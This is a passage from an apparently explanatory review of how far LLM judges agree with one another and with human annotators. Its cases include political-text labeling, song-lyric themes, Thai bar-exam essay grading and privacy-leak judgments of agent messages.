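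Researchers often attribute such differences to transparency, meaning how clearly the wording of an item or criterion shows what is being measured and where in the text to look for it. For example, "Does the reply name a delivery date?" is much more transparent than "Is the reply reassuring?"

### Texts that divide people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one yes/no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses emotive rhetoric. For each question, the researchers drew 100 texts at random from the original study. Thirteen model judges, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled every text. The three researchers also labeled every text, following the same written instructions and without discussing hard cases.

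Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three annotators, then called a text clear if the other two gave it the same label and ambiguous if they did not. They checked how often each judge matched the one set aside, and repeated this with each annotator in turn. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the judges' average agreement with the annotator set aside was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65.

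Part of this drop comes from the human labels rather than the judges. When two people disagree about a text, the third person's label is hard to predict, so even an excellent judge will match it less often.

Gini impurity avoids this problem because it uses only the judges' labels. If p is the share of judges that answer yes, then

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

The value is 0 when all judges agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and a 3–2 split gives 0.48. The value equals the chance that two labels drawn at random from the panel differ, if the same judge can be drawn twice. For a panel of 13, multiplying it by 13/12 gives the chance that two different judges disagree, which is easier to interpret.

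| | Texts on which all three people agreed | Texts that split them |
|---|---|---|
| Gini impurity, seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Gini impurity, seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |
| Two judges disagree, higher human agreement | 8% | 27% |
| Two judges disagree, lower human agreement | 9% | 26% |

Two judges were about three times as likely to disagree over a text if it had divided the human annotators. For most judges, small changes to the prompt also altered more labels on these texts. The annotators were the researchers, but 165 crowd workers who each labeled 20 texts also disagreed more on the texts that had split the researchers, though the difference was smaller. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels, a measure of disagreement, was 0.10 higher on those texts.

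Disagreement between people does not show whether the text or the instructions caused it. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one study, alpha between the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so some of the texts had been ambiguous only under the old wording. People can also disagree because a text is long and one of them missed a sentence. And many clear texts are probably easy for everyone to judge because they have nothing to do with the question.

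For texts that stay ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose 15 of the shop's 100 replies are ambiguous and 80 of the other 85 pass. The pass rate is then between 80%, if all the ambiguous replies fail, and 95%, if they all pass. The shop could use disagreement between judges to estimate which replies are ambiguous, and correct the estimate by having a person read a random sample.

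Two other studies varied the texts but kept the judges and criteria the same. In *MÖVE*, alpha between three judges on factual correctness was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries. The answers are shorter and more constrained, so judges have less room to decide what counts as accurate. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had two judges check reports from three AI research systems against the same 931 criteria. Kappa was 0.65 for the clearly weakest system and 0.40 for the best one. Judges may agree more easily on obvious failures, but kappa also depends on the share of criteria a system meets, which differed between the systems.

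### Questions that divide people

If texts that divide people also divide judges, one might expect the same of questions. The evidence for this is weaker.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. Each result was a weighted kappa between a model's scores and human scores. Hardy tested whether models matched people better on questions where human raters agreed more with one another, and estimated an effect of 0.00 (interval −0.27 to 0.28). Models agreed less with human raters on questions about reading passages than on science questions, with an estimated effect of −0.21 (−0.37 to −0.03). Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of such coefficients.

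This result doesn't contradict the finding about ambiguous texts, because the two analyses differ. Hardy measures agreement between models and people, while Gini impurity measures disagreement among models. Hardy compares ten questions, and Nakamura and colleagues compare individual texts within a question. The short answers received scores on a scale, while the political texts received yes/no labels. The pooled results also include older models and models trained specially for scoring.

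Differences among the questions and texts probably matter most. Suppose people split on 10% of the answers to a question about a poem and 30% of the answers to a question about an experiment. Within each question, models may do worse on the answers that split people. But they could still do worse on the poetry question overall if children's spelling or indirect phrasing makes them err more often on all its answers. Hardy offers a similar explanation, in which human disagreement comes from vague rubrics and subjective readings, while models struggle with children's writing and the wording of prompts.

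When Nakamura and colleagues compared whole questions, however, they found that judges agreed more with people where people agreed more with each other. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, alpha between people averaged 0.61, and alpha between judges and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, depending on the judge. In the other seven, alpha between people averaged 0.28, and alpha between judges and people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. These ranges exclude Mistral 7B, which did worse.

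Some of this relationship comes from how common the labels are. People agreed on 90% of texts about commercial issues and 72% of texts about gun control. Alpha was still lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41), because few texts concerned commercial issues. A rare label lowers alpha for both people and judges, so their alphas can rise and fall together even if people and judges find different questions hard.

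In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether descriptions of rituals mentioned each of six kinds of behavior performed in unison. Two people had labeled each description independently.

| Behavior in unison | Kappa between two people | Average kappa between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.27 |
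| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Other rhythmic movement | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.63, and Goodall and colleagues report a similar correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and the judges' accuracy. With only six behaviors, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

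Two unusual judges partly explain the low average agreement between judges. Llama 3.2, a small model, reported nearly every behavior as present. Perplexity Sonar did not receive the description of each ritual and had to search the web for it instead. Among the other five judges, the average kappa was 0.42, still below the average of 0.57 between people. The pair that agreed most, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5 Nano, had a kappa of 0.60.

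Human disagreement is a fairly good guide to which texts will divide model judges, but a less certain guide to which questions will. A team that wants to know how its judges handle a new question should test them on that question, even if its own members find the question easy.

### Using agreement to choose tasks

A researcher without human labels could use agreement between judges to find out which tasks they can do. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) proposed this after comparing models with people on ten tasks, such as rating summaries of computer code. Across the tasks, average alpha between the three best models of the time (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their alpha against people.

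They suggested that a model could replace one human rating on each item if it was above a threshold of 0.5, and that otherwise it should do so only on items where it was confident. They advised against replacing more than one person, because the models agreed with one another so well that adding several would inflate the overall agreement.

| Task | Between people | Between models | Models with people |
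|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Is a code summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Does a sentence describe a cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Did a code change resolve a warning? | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The models agreed strongly with one another about conciseness, but people hardly agreed at all. Ahmed and colleagues plausibly attribute this exception to inconsistent human ratings. If they are right, the models' agreement shows only that they share a notion of conciseness. People agreed about warnings from tools that check code for errors, but models did not.

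The threshold correctly excluded two tasks, one about cause and effect and one about warnings, on which the models matched people poorly. It was less informative about the eight tasks that passed. Among these, the models' alpha with people ranged from 0.21 to 0.77, and the rank correlation between that alpha and the models' alpha with one another drops to about 0.42. Low agreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but a task needs more than high agreement to be approved. Han and Kim later found that a rewritten rubric can also raise agreement between judges without bringing them closer to people, which would make such a threshold easier to pass.

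### Four themes in song lyrics

Agreement between judges can vary widely with the question, even on the same texts. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, had five models from 2024 and 2025 label tens of thousands of lyrics. The models judged whether the person in the song has high or low self-esteem, has high or low self-control, seeks to belong, and seeks recognition. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for all five judges in two rounds and compares GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 38,394 lyrics, using each judge's most frequent label.

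| Theme | Kappa, five judges, rounds 1 and 2 | Share of songs with the theme | Raw agreement, two judges | Kappa, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 0.605, 0.608 | 32% | 92.3% | 0.82 |
| High self-control | 0.481, 0.479 | 42% | 91.0% | 0.75 |
| Seeking belonging | 0.442, 0.442 | 63% | 80.3% | 0.34 |
| Seeking recognition | 0.421, 0.419 | 14% | 90.9% | 0.51 |

The shares in the third column come from a separate set of 1,572 songs with human-checked labels. The kappas hardly changed between rounds, so the differences between themes are not random noise. But both rounds used the same prompt and the same judges, so the repetition doesn't show what caused the differences.

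One possible cause is how openly the lyrics express each theme. Singers often state their confidence or self-doubt outright, while a wish for recognition may have to be inferred. The prompt also named the four themes without defining them. Smith and colleagues describe belonging as an orientation toward connection, acceptance or affiliation, but the prompt omitted this description and left open whether a song about missing one person counts.

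The other candidate is rarity. Only 14% of the checked songs show a wish for recognition, and a rare label lowers kappa. The two-judge comparison makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini split on 7.7% of lyrics for self-esteem and 9.1% for recognition, which is a small difference. But the reported kappas imply that chance agreement was about 58% for self-esteem and 81% for recognition. If the judges had split on only 7.7% of lyrics for recognition too, kappa would still have been just 0.59:

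(0.923 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.59

So most of the gap between 0.82 and 0.51 comes from how unevenly the judges used the two labels. The same may be true of all five judges. If they found the themes as often as people did in the checked songs, their raw agreement would be about 83% for self-esteem (kappa 0.61) and slightly higher, about 86%, for recognition (kappa 0.42).

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had 91% raw agreement on recognition, but that does not mean the theme is easy to find. If one model used each label as often as the other did, both found recognition in only about 39% of the songs where at least one of them did, compared with about 77% for high self-esteem. Someone looking for songs about recognition would get rather different lists from the two judges.

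Rarity cannot explain the low kappa for belonging, because belonging is the most common theme in the checked songs. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini disagreed on nearly 20% of lyrics for this theme, more than twice as many as for self-esteem. Even with belonging's uneven labels, a disagreement rate of 7.7% would have produced a kappa of 0.74 instead of 0.34. The two judges seem to apply this label differently, and the missing definition is a plausible reason.

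Judges' own inconsistency also lowered agreement between them. When a judge labeled the same lyrics three times, kappa between its runs was 0.72 to 0.83 for self-esteem, depending on the judge, but only 0.47 to 0.68 for recognition. The rough ceiling described earlier puts the highest possible kappa between judges at an average of about 0.79 for self-esteem and 0.61 for recognition. The five judges reached 77% of the ceiling for self-esteem, 69% for recognition, 67% for self-control and 65% for belonging, so recognition no longer ranks last. The estimate is rough because the repeated runs covered different numbers of songs for each judge, but it also suggests that recognition is not unusually divisive after accounting for its rarity and the judges' own inconsistency.

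### A criterion that judges can count

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* seems to offer better evidence for transparency. It compares a system that retrieved passages from research papers with one that browsed a wiki a model had compiled from the same papers. Each system answered 13 questions, and two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria.

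| Criterion | ICC | Gemini's average minus GPT-5.4's | Correlation between the judges' preferences for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines material from at least two papers | 0.81 | +0.19 | 0.71 |
| Forms a unified account | 0.45 | +1.12 | 0.31 |
| Names contradictory findings | 0.25 | +1.50 | 0.30 |
| Is grounded in its sources | 0.04 | +2.27 | 0.32 |

The first criterion is defined by something that can be counted, while groundedness is the most holistic of the four. On groundedness, the judges scored different systems higher. GPT-5.4 gave the passage system an average of 7.00 and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave them 8.15 and 9.69. On one question, GPT-5.4 gave the passage system 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave them 4 and 10.

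The countable criterion also had a wider spread of scores, which raises the ICC. Both judges gave the passage system a little over 5 on it and the wiki between 9 and 10. On groundedness, Gemini's scores for the wiki were close to the maximum, which left little variation for the judges to agree about. This is less of a problem for the last column, which compares how strongly each judge preferred one system on each question, so an average difference between the systems does not affect it. Agreement there is still much higher on the countable criterion, though there were only 13 questions.

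Concreteness explains the order of the other criteria less well. A judge could also count contradictory findings, but the ICC for that criterion was lower than for whether an answer forms a unified account, which is a matter of overall impression. The study preregistered its comparison of the two systems but not this comparison of criteria, and it does not claim that concreteness caused the difference. Four criteria and 26 answers are too few to separate the effect of concreteness from the effects of difficulty, the spread of the scores and the way each system writes.

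### Changing transparency directly

All these comparisons are between different questions, not between transparent and opaque versions of the same question. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports that a concept's clarity, concreteness and objectivity predicted GPT-4's performance better than the size of the codebook did, but this finding also comes from comparing different questions. No published experiment appears to have changed only an item's transparency and measured how far judges then agree. The rubric rewrites in the previous section come close, but they targeted contested clauses, and the transparency of the old and new versions was not measured.

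*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) asks AI agents unsolved biomedical questions, so judges have no correct answers to compare with. Judges first scored each answer on a few abstract dimensions, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.35. Jeong then had a model write a checklist of five to eight concrete requirements for each question, and every judge used the same checklist. The correlation rose to 0.82.

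One question is whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its checklist requires an answer to mention a particular protein mechanism, to acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and to avoid claiming that any is proven. The judge scores each requirement 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The final score is an average that gives more weight to important requirements.

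A checklist like this is much more transparent than an abstract dimension, but three other changes could also raise agreement. The checklist gives judges facts they might not have known, replaces a continuous scale with three levels, and averages several small decisions, so that some errors cancel out. Jeong has not compared the checklist scores with experts' scores, so there is no evidence yet that they are better. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve evaluation.

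Judges can also agree closely with each other on a concrete question but differ from people. Jeong had two judges decide whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, and kappa between the judges was 0.76. In a preliminary check by non-experts, their kappa with the judges was only 0.29 and 0.51.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* suggests that a more direct test of transparency would be to write the same criterion at several levels of specificity. It is hard to make a criterion more specific without changing what it measures. If the shop replaced "Is the reply reassuring?" with "Does the reply name a delivery date?", its judges would almost certainly agree more, but a reply can name a date three months away without reassuring the customer. Nakamura and colleagues describe the same trade-off for keyword counts, which anyone can repeat exactly but which often miss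 the concept the researcher wanted to measure.

The shop could avoid this by editing the replies instead of the question. It could write each promise once explicitly ("we will refund you") and once by implication ("you won't be out of pocket"), and have people confirm that both versions make the same promise. If the judges agreed more on the explicit versions with the same rubric, transparency would be the likely cause.

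## A bar exam whose grading rules leave a gap

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three human examiners and 26 model judges score the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. The grading rules left a case open, and the human examiners split over it, but most of the models did not. One would expect such a gap to divide the models too, as vague reassurances divided the shop's five judges.

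### The grading scale

The answers came from a mock exam in early 2026. Forty-two people preparing for the bar and eight language models answered three questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners had written the questions and an official solution to each. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question, without knowing that models had written some of them. For five participants, the other two examiners then marked each answer too, so 15 answers received three human scores.

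Examiners and model judges worked from the same four texts: the question, the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation, the model answer and the candidate's essay. Each model judge returned a tier, a score and a one-paragraph reason. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose three main judges in advance for closer study: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The regulation has eight tiers, based on whether the conclusion matches the model answer and how good the reasoning is. Each tier allows a range of points out of 10.

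| Reasoning | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no tier |

The grading rules weight reasoning so heavily that a wrong conclusion with good reasoning scores higher than a right conclusion with unusable reasoning. The score ranges for right and wrong conclusions also overlap, so a 4 can mean a wrong conclusion argued well or a right one argued only passably.

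The regulation does not define "unusable", "acceptable" or "good", so examiners rely on their training and experience. This leaves open how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the statute that decides the question. Such an answer earns at most 1 point if the omission makes the reasoning unusable, but 7 or 8 if the reasoning still counts as good.

### One answer, six scores

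The gap mattered on a question about an electrical goods company. The company replaced its directors on 26 February 2012 and registered the change two days later, but the government had not yet published it in the Royal Gazette. On 1 March, two of the former directors ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Part (a) asks whether the seller can make the company pay. Part (b) is a separate scenario in which two of the new directors order refrigerators from another seller, and the company refuses delivery because the Gazette has not published their appointment. It asks whether that seller can claim damages.

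In the model answer, both sellers win. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company disown the former directors' contract in part (a), but Section 1023/1 makes an exception for a seller who acted in good faith, and that exception applies here. In part (b), the new directors already had authority, because publication only notifies outsiders. Each part is worth five points.

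The candidate who wrote answer C1 reached both conclusions. For part (a), the candidate argued that outsiders could not be expected to know about an unpublished change, and that buying refrigerators fell within the company's purpose, so the law protected the seller. The candidate never mentioned Section 1023/1.

| Rater | Score | Treatment of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Decisive, so the answer earns minimal credit |
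| Examiner B | 7 | The exception is implicit but not named |
| Examiner C | 8 | Acceptable |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | Lowers the reasoning to "acceptable" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Lowers the reasoning to "acceptable" |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Lowers the reasoning to "acceptable" |

All six accepted the conclusions, and all three judges noticed the missing section. The six disagreed about how much the omission should lower the score. The judges' scores are closer to B's and C's than to A's, but the judges hold a third position, that the omission lowers the answer by a tier without ruining it.

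The regulation gives graders more guidance here than the split suggests, because they must score each issue in a question separately. Suppose a strict grader finds the reasoning unusable in part (a) and good in part (b). Part (a) then earns at most 0.5 of its five points and part (b) earns 3.5 to 4, for a total of 3.5 to 4.5. A total of 1 would require part (b) to be nearly worthless too, and A's published comment contains no criticism of it. The judges may not have scored the parts separately, since they were prompted to give a single tier for the whole answer.

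It is also unclear what the raters saw. A and all three judges credited the candidate with citing Section 1023, and two of the judges added Section 1022. In the published English translation, the candidate cites only Section 66, on a company's purpose. Either the translation lost some citations or four raters credited the candidate with a citation that is not in the essay. If the judges did make that mistake, they share an error that can't be seen from their close scores.

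### Where the two panels agree

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the three examiners with the three main judges using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Answers | Alpha, examiners | Alpha, main judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five answers to the company-director question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| All except the three contested answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

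On the ten answers that the rules cover, people and models agreed equally well. Over all 15, the models agreed far more than the people did, but the samples are small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.76.

Only three of the five answers to the company-director question are contested. They account for 72% of the examiners' total disagreement, measured in squared points.

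| Answer | Examiners A, B and C | Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1, 7, 8 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| C2 | 1, 7, 7 | 7, 5.5, 7 |
| C3 | 2, 6, 6.5 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |

A generally grades slightly more harshly than B and C, but not by enough to explain this disagreement. On the other 12 answers, A averaged 5.5 points, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C. On the three contested answers, A averaged 1.33, while B and C averaged about 7.

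The low human alpha comes almost entirely from A. Alpha between B and C is 0.76, about the same as among the three judges. Every panel of three that includes A, whether the other two are people or models, has an alpha of 0.49 or less, and every panel without A reaches at least 0.63. The result therefore shows that one examiner took a view of three answers that none of the main judges shared, not that models generally mark law essays more consistently than people do.

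Inconsistency between runs hardly affected the comparison. When the researchers ran each main judge three more times, GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest self-agreement, at 0.877, followed by Gemini at 0.945 and Claude at 0.998. By the square-root rule given earlier, these figures would allow an average agreement between judges of up to about 0.94.

However, graders sometimes gave the same score while judging the answer differently. On C2, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave 7, but Claude credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while GPT-5.4 Pro found that the essay did not state the exception explicitly. On C4, an answer about a partnership, examiner B and Claude both gave 4. B judged the conclusion wrong but well argued, while Claude judged it right but only passably argued. Alpha counts both pairs as perfect agreement, so a study using this scale should also compare the tiers.

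### All 26 judges

The other 23 judges included large and small models, some open and some closed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified every judge by its average score on the three contested answers. A's scores ranged from 1 to 2, and B's and C's from 6 to 8. They placed a judge on a side if its average was within one point of that side's range.

| Average on the contested answers | Number of judges |
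|---|---|
| 3 or less (A's side) | 1 |
| Between 3 and 5 | 3 |
| From 5 to just below 6 (near B and C) | 4 |
| From 6 to 8 (the range of B and C) | 16 |
| Above 8 (also near B and C) | 2 |

22 of the 26 judges scored in or near the majority's range. They agreed that the omission was not fatal, but they agreed much less on how many points to deduct for it, and their average scores ranged from 5.17 to 8.5. Their alpha over all 15 answers was 0.56, well below the 0.77 of the three main judges and the 0.76 of examiners B and C.

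Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, sided with A. It gave C2 a 1 and C3 a 0.5, arguing much as A did that the essay omitted a decisive section and so its reasoning was unusable. But it gave C1 a 5.5, and its scores over all 15 answers correlated with A's at only 0.22. So a model can produce the strict argument, but none of the 26 applied it consistently.

Stronger models were no more likely to take the strict view. Eight of the judges had also taken the exam, with totals from 8 to 20 out of 30. As judges, seven sided with B and C, and the eighth fell in between. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested whether models with lower exam scores sided with the majority more strongly. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation was −0.34, not statistically significant with eight models, and reached −0.90 only after they dropped one model.

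The researchers warn that choosing a judge by its agreement with a human panel, the usual method, would favor the majority's view. On C1, the three examiners' scores average 5.33. A judge that gave 1, as examiner A did, would miss that average by 4.33 points, and a judge that gave 7, as B did, would miss it by 1.67. A judge that gave 5.5 would miss it by only 0.17, although no examiner gave a score close to 5.5. This selection effect cannot explain the study's own result, because the researchers did not pick the judges for their agreement with people. The models may instead share habits from their training.

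### Judges that misuse the scale

Some small models lowered agreement for reasons unrelated to the gap in the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the 15 answers only two different scores, 3.5 nine times and 7.5 six times. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it apparently understood the essays, but its scores did not reflect most of the differences between them.

Haiku probably chose a tier and then always gave the midpoint of its range, though Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe its scoring as a pass/fail habit. A score of 3.5 is the midpoint of the tier for a right conclusion with somewhat acceptable reasoning, and 7.5 is the midpoint of the tier for good reasoning. On the full set of 150 answers, Haiku also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5, which are midpoints too. Always choosing the midpoint would also explain why it never gave a whole number.

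This matters mainly because Haiku never gave 5.5 on these 15 answers, while the main judges often did. Any answer that another judge scores 5.5 is therefore two points away from both of the scores Haiku used, whereas two of the main judges typically differ by only about one point.

GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have ignored the part of the scale that concerns reasoning. It often wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then chose the tier for good reasoning because the conclusion was right. It gave the contested answers 7.5 or 8. Its average over all 150 answers was 6.39, while the other raters' averages ranged from 4.6 to 5.1. Across the 15 shared answers, its scores correlated at −0.21 with B's. Mini is one of the 22 judges that sided with B and C, so at least one judge in that group reached a lenient score by disregarding the reasoning rather than by deciding that the omission was minor.

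Rewriting the rule about omitted statutes would not fix either fault. A researcher could detect Haiku's fault by listing the values each judge uses, and Mini's by comparing the tiers it chooses with the reasons it gives.

### Removing the regulation or the model answer

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested what each input contributed by removing one at a time and having the three main judges score the 15 answers again.

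| Texts given to the judges, besides the question and essay | Alpha, main judges |
|---|---|
| Regulation and model answer | 0.77 |
| Model answer only | 0.57 |
| Regulation only | 0.47 |

The regulation specified how to turn an opinion into a number. If two judges both think an essay reaches the right conclusion with acceptable reasoning, the regulation requires both to give it 5 or 6. Without that rule, one might give 5 and the other 8.

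Part of the drop probably came from a change in severity. GPT-5.4 Pro's average score rose by 0.87 when the regulation was missing. If it had added 0.87 to each of its scores while the other judges' scores stayed the same, alpha would have fallen to 0.66, about half of the observed drop.

The model answer gave the judges the correct outcome and the statute that decided it. Without it, each judge had to work out both from the question alone, and the three main judges would probably have disagreed. When they took the exam themselves, Gemini scored 9 out of 10 on the partnership question, Claude 6 and GPT-5.4 Pro 2. A judge that reached the wrong solution may mark a correct conclusion as wrong, and that error alone lowers a well-reasoned essay's score from 7 or 8 to between 2 and 4.

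Both drops are much larger than the variation between repeated runs with full inputs, where alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.82. They are less certain to carry over to other essays, because the 95% interval for the original alpha of 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that even the judges given fewer inputs agreed more than the examiners, whose alpha was 0.36 with all the inputs. This comparison favors the judges because the examiners' alpha was low mainly due to A's scores on three answers. Without the model answer, the judges agreed much less than B and C did.

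*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a similar experiment on German law exams, had 27 models grade 87 student solutions and compared their grades with human ones. Giving the models a grading scheme helped more than giving them a model answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, reports that when GPT-5 received both, its weighted kappa with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law.

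The two studies are compatible. The German schemes list the points for each element of a particular solution, so they contain much of the law that a model answer would supply, whereas the Thai regulation is the same for every question and contains none of it. *GradeLegal* also measured the models' agreement with human graders, not with one another, and the extra material lowered that agreement for GPT-5.1.

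### A minority of one

The study has only 15 answers, all from one exam. Only three fall into the gap, and all three answer the same question. The "minority reading" is one examiner's view, so it is hard to say whether the models missed a legitimate school of thought or an unusual opinion.

With one strict examiner out of three, the true share of strict examiners could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The models' near-uniformity is surprising only if that share is fairly large. The 26 judges come from nine developers, and models from one developer may well share a view. If each developer's models acted as one examiner drawn at random, the chance that none of the nine was strict would be 2.6% with a third of all examiners strict, and 39% with a tenth strict.

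It is also unclear whether A applied one consistent rule. A criticized C1 for the missing section but C2 for the argument itself. A objected that the candidate in C2 ignored the difference between registering the change and publishing it, and so reached the right result by the wrong route. B and C may have overlooked this point or considered it minor.

The examiner who marked all 50 answers to a question was also responsible for its model answer. For the company-director question, that was B, who gave the contested answers 7, 7 and 6. B's solution depends on Section 1023/1, yet B did not think a candidate had to name it to earn a good mark. This is some evidence that the lenient view was intended. The judges may also have had a reason to side with B, if B's solution reflects how B thinks about the question.

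Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not have the examiners discuss sample answers before marking, to preserve differences in interpretation. Many high-stakes exams include this discussion, and also have two people mark each answer and settle their differences. A short discussion might have brought A closer to the others, or persuaded the others to be stricter.

Law graders often disagree with one another. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, with a single-grader ICC of 0.58. Nagl also cites a figure of 0.63 for the German graders in *BenGER*. In a German mock exam, each essay had 15 or 16 graders, and the gap between its highest and lowest grade averaged 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. With that many graders per essay, a researcher could tell a minority view shared by several graders from one grader's habit.

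### The same pattern elsewhere

In an American experiment, models also converged where experts split. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided for an earlier study. A driver and passenger from one state crash in another, and the court must choose which state's law applies. In some versions, a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people live.

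GPT-5 chose the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. The human judges chose it 52% of the time. With each version of the case weighted equally, the human rate was about 77% under the firm rule and 45% under the looser standard.

Under the firm rule, the models were right more often than the human judges. The looser standard is closer to the Thai gap, because Posner and Saran doubt that it requires the designers' answer. The human judges may have used the discretion the standard allows, perhaps to avoid a cap on the injured passenger's damages, while the models always chose the same reading.

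A gap in the rules does not always lead models to agree. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that ambiguous rules made a panel of models disagree and clarifying the rules made their judgments more consistent.

The Thai judges' shared reading already affects a larger benchmark. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tests language models on 1,670 items drawn from Thai court decisions. It grades the answers under the same regulation and uses the median score of the same three main judges. For C1, C2 and C3, that median would be 5.5, 7 and 5.5, while examiner A gave 1, 1 and 2. A model that often reaches the right result without citing the decisive statute could therefore score several points higher per answer than a strict examiner would give it.

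This probably matters most for models that answer from memory, because they are given no legal texts to cite. *NitiBench+* also reports separately how closely each model's citations match the court's, so readers can still see omissions that the main score treats leniently.

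## Showing judges how people decided similar cases

The shop's manager could mark a few vague replies and show them to the judges instead of rewriting the clause about promises. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a harder question: whether a message written by an AI agent leaks private details or omits details that the recipient needs.

### The cases and the annotations

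In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. The agent finds this information in a database, next to medical notes about malnourished children and a breastfeeding mother.

Each scenario comes with two reference responses written by language models. People recruited online marked whether each response leaked or omitted anything, and explained why. One response to the ration request gave only the fields the aid worker had asked for. The other added the medical notes, and an annotator marked it as a leak, naming the children's measurements, the mother's swelling and the signs of severe malnutrition. The full dataset has 3,516 annotations by 599 people on 1,350 scenarios, 200 of which form the test set.

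Four judges then checked new responses that 12 model runs produced for the test scenarios. Every judge saw the user's request, the agent's stored memories and the results of its database searches. In one condition, the judges also saw the two reference responses and each annotator's notes on them, which the prompt described as "guidance, not ground truth".

### Agreement between the judges

The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges, without and with the annotations.

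| Pair of judges | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 → 0.74 | 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.5 | 0.35 → 0.66 | 0.20 → 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 → 0.67 | 0.18 → 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 0.24 → 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
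| Average | 0.47 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.44 |

The judges in every pair agreed with each other more on both questions when they were shown the annotations. On leaks, agreement rose by 0.24 and 0.29 for the two same-company pairs and by between 0.16 and 0.31 for the four mixed pairs, so the effect does not depend on the judges coming from the same company.

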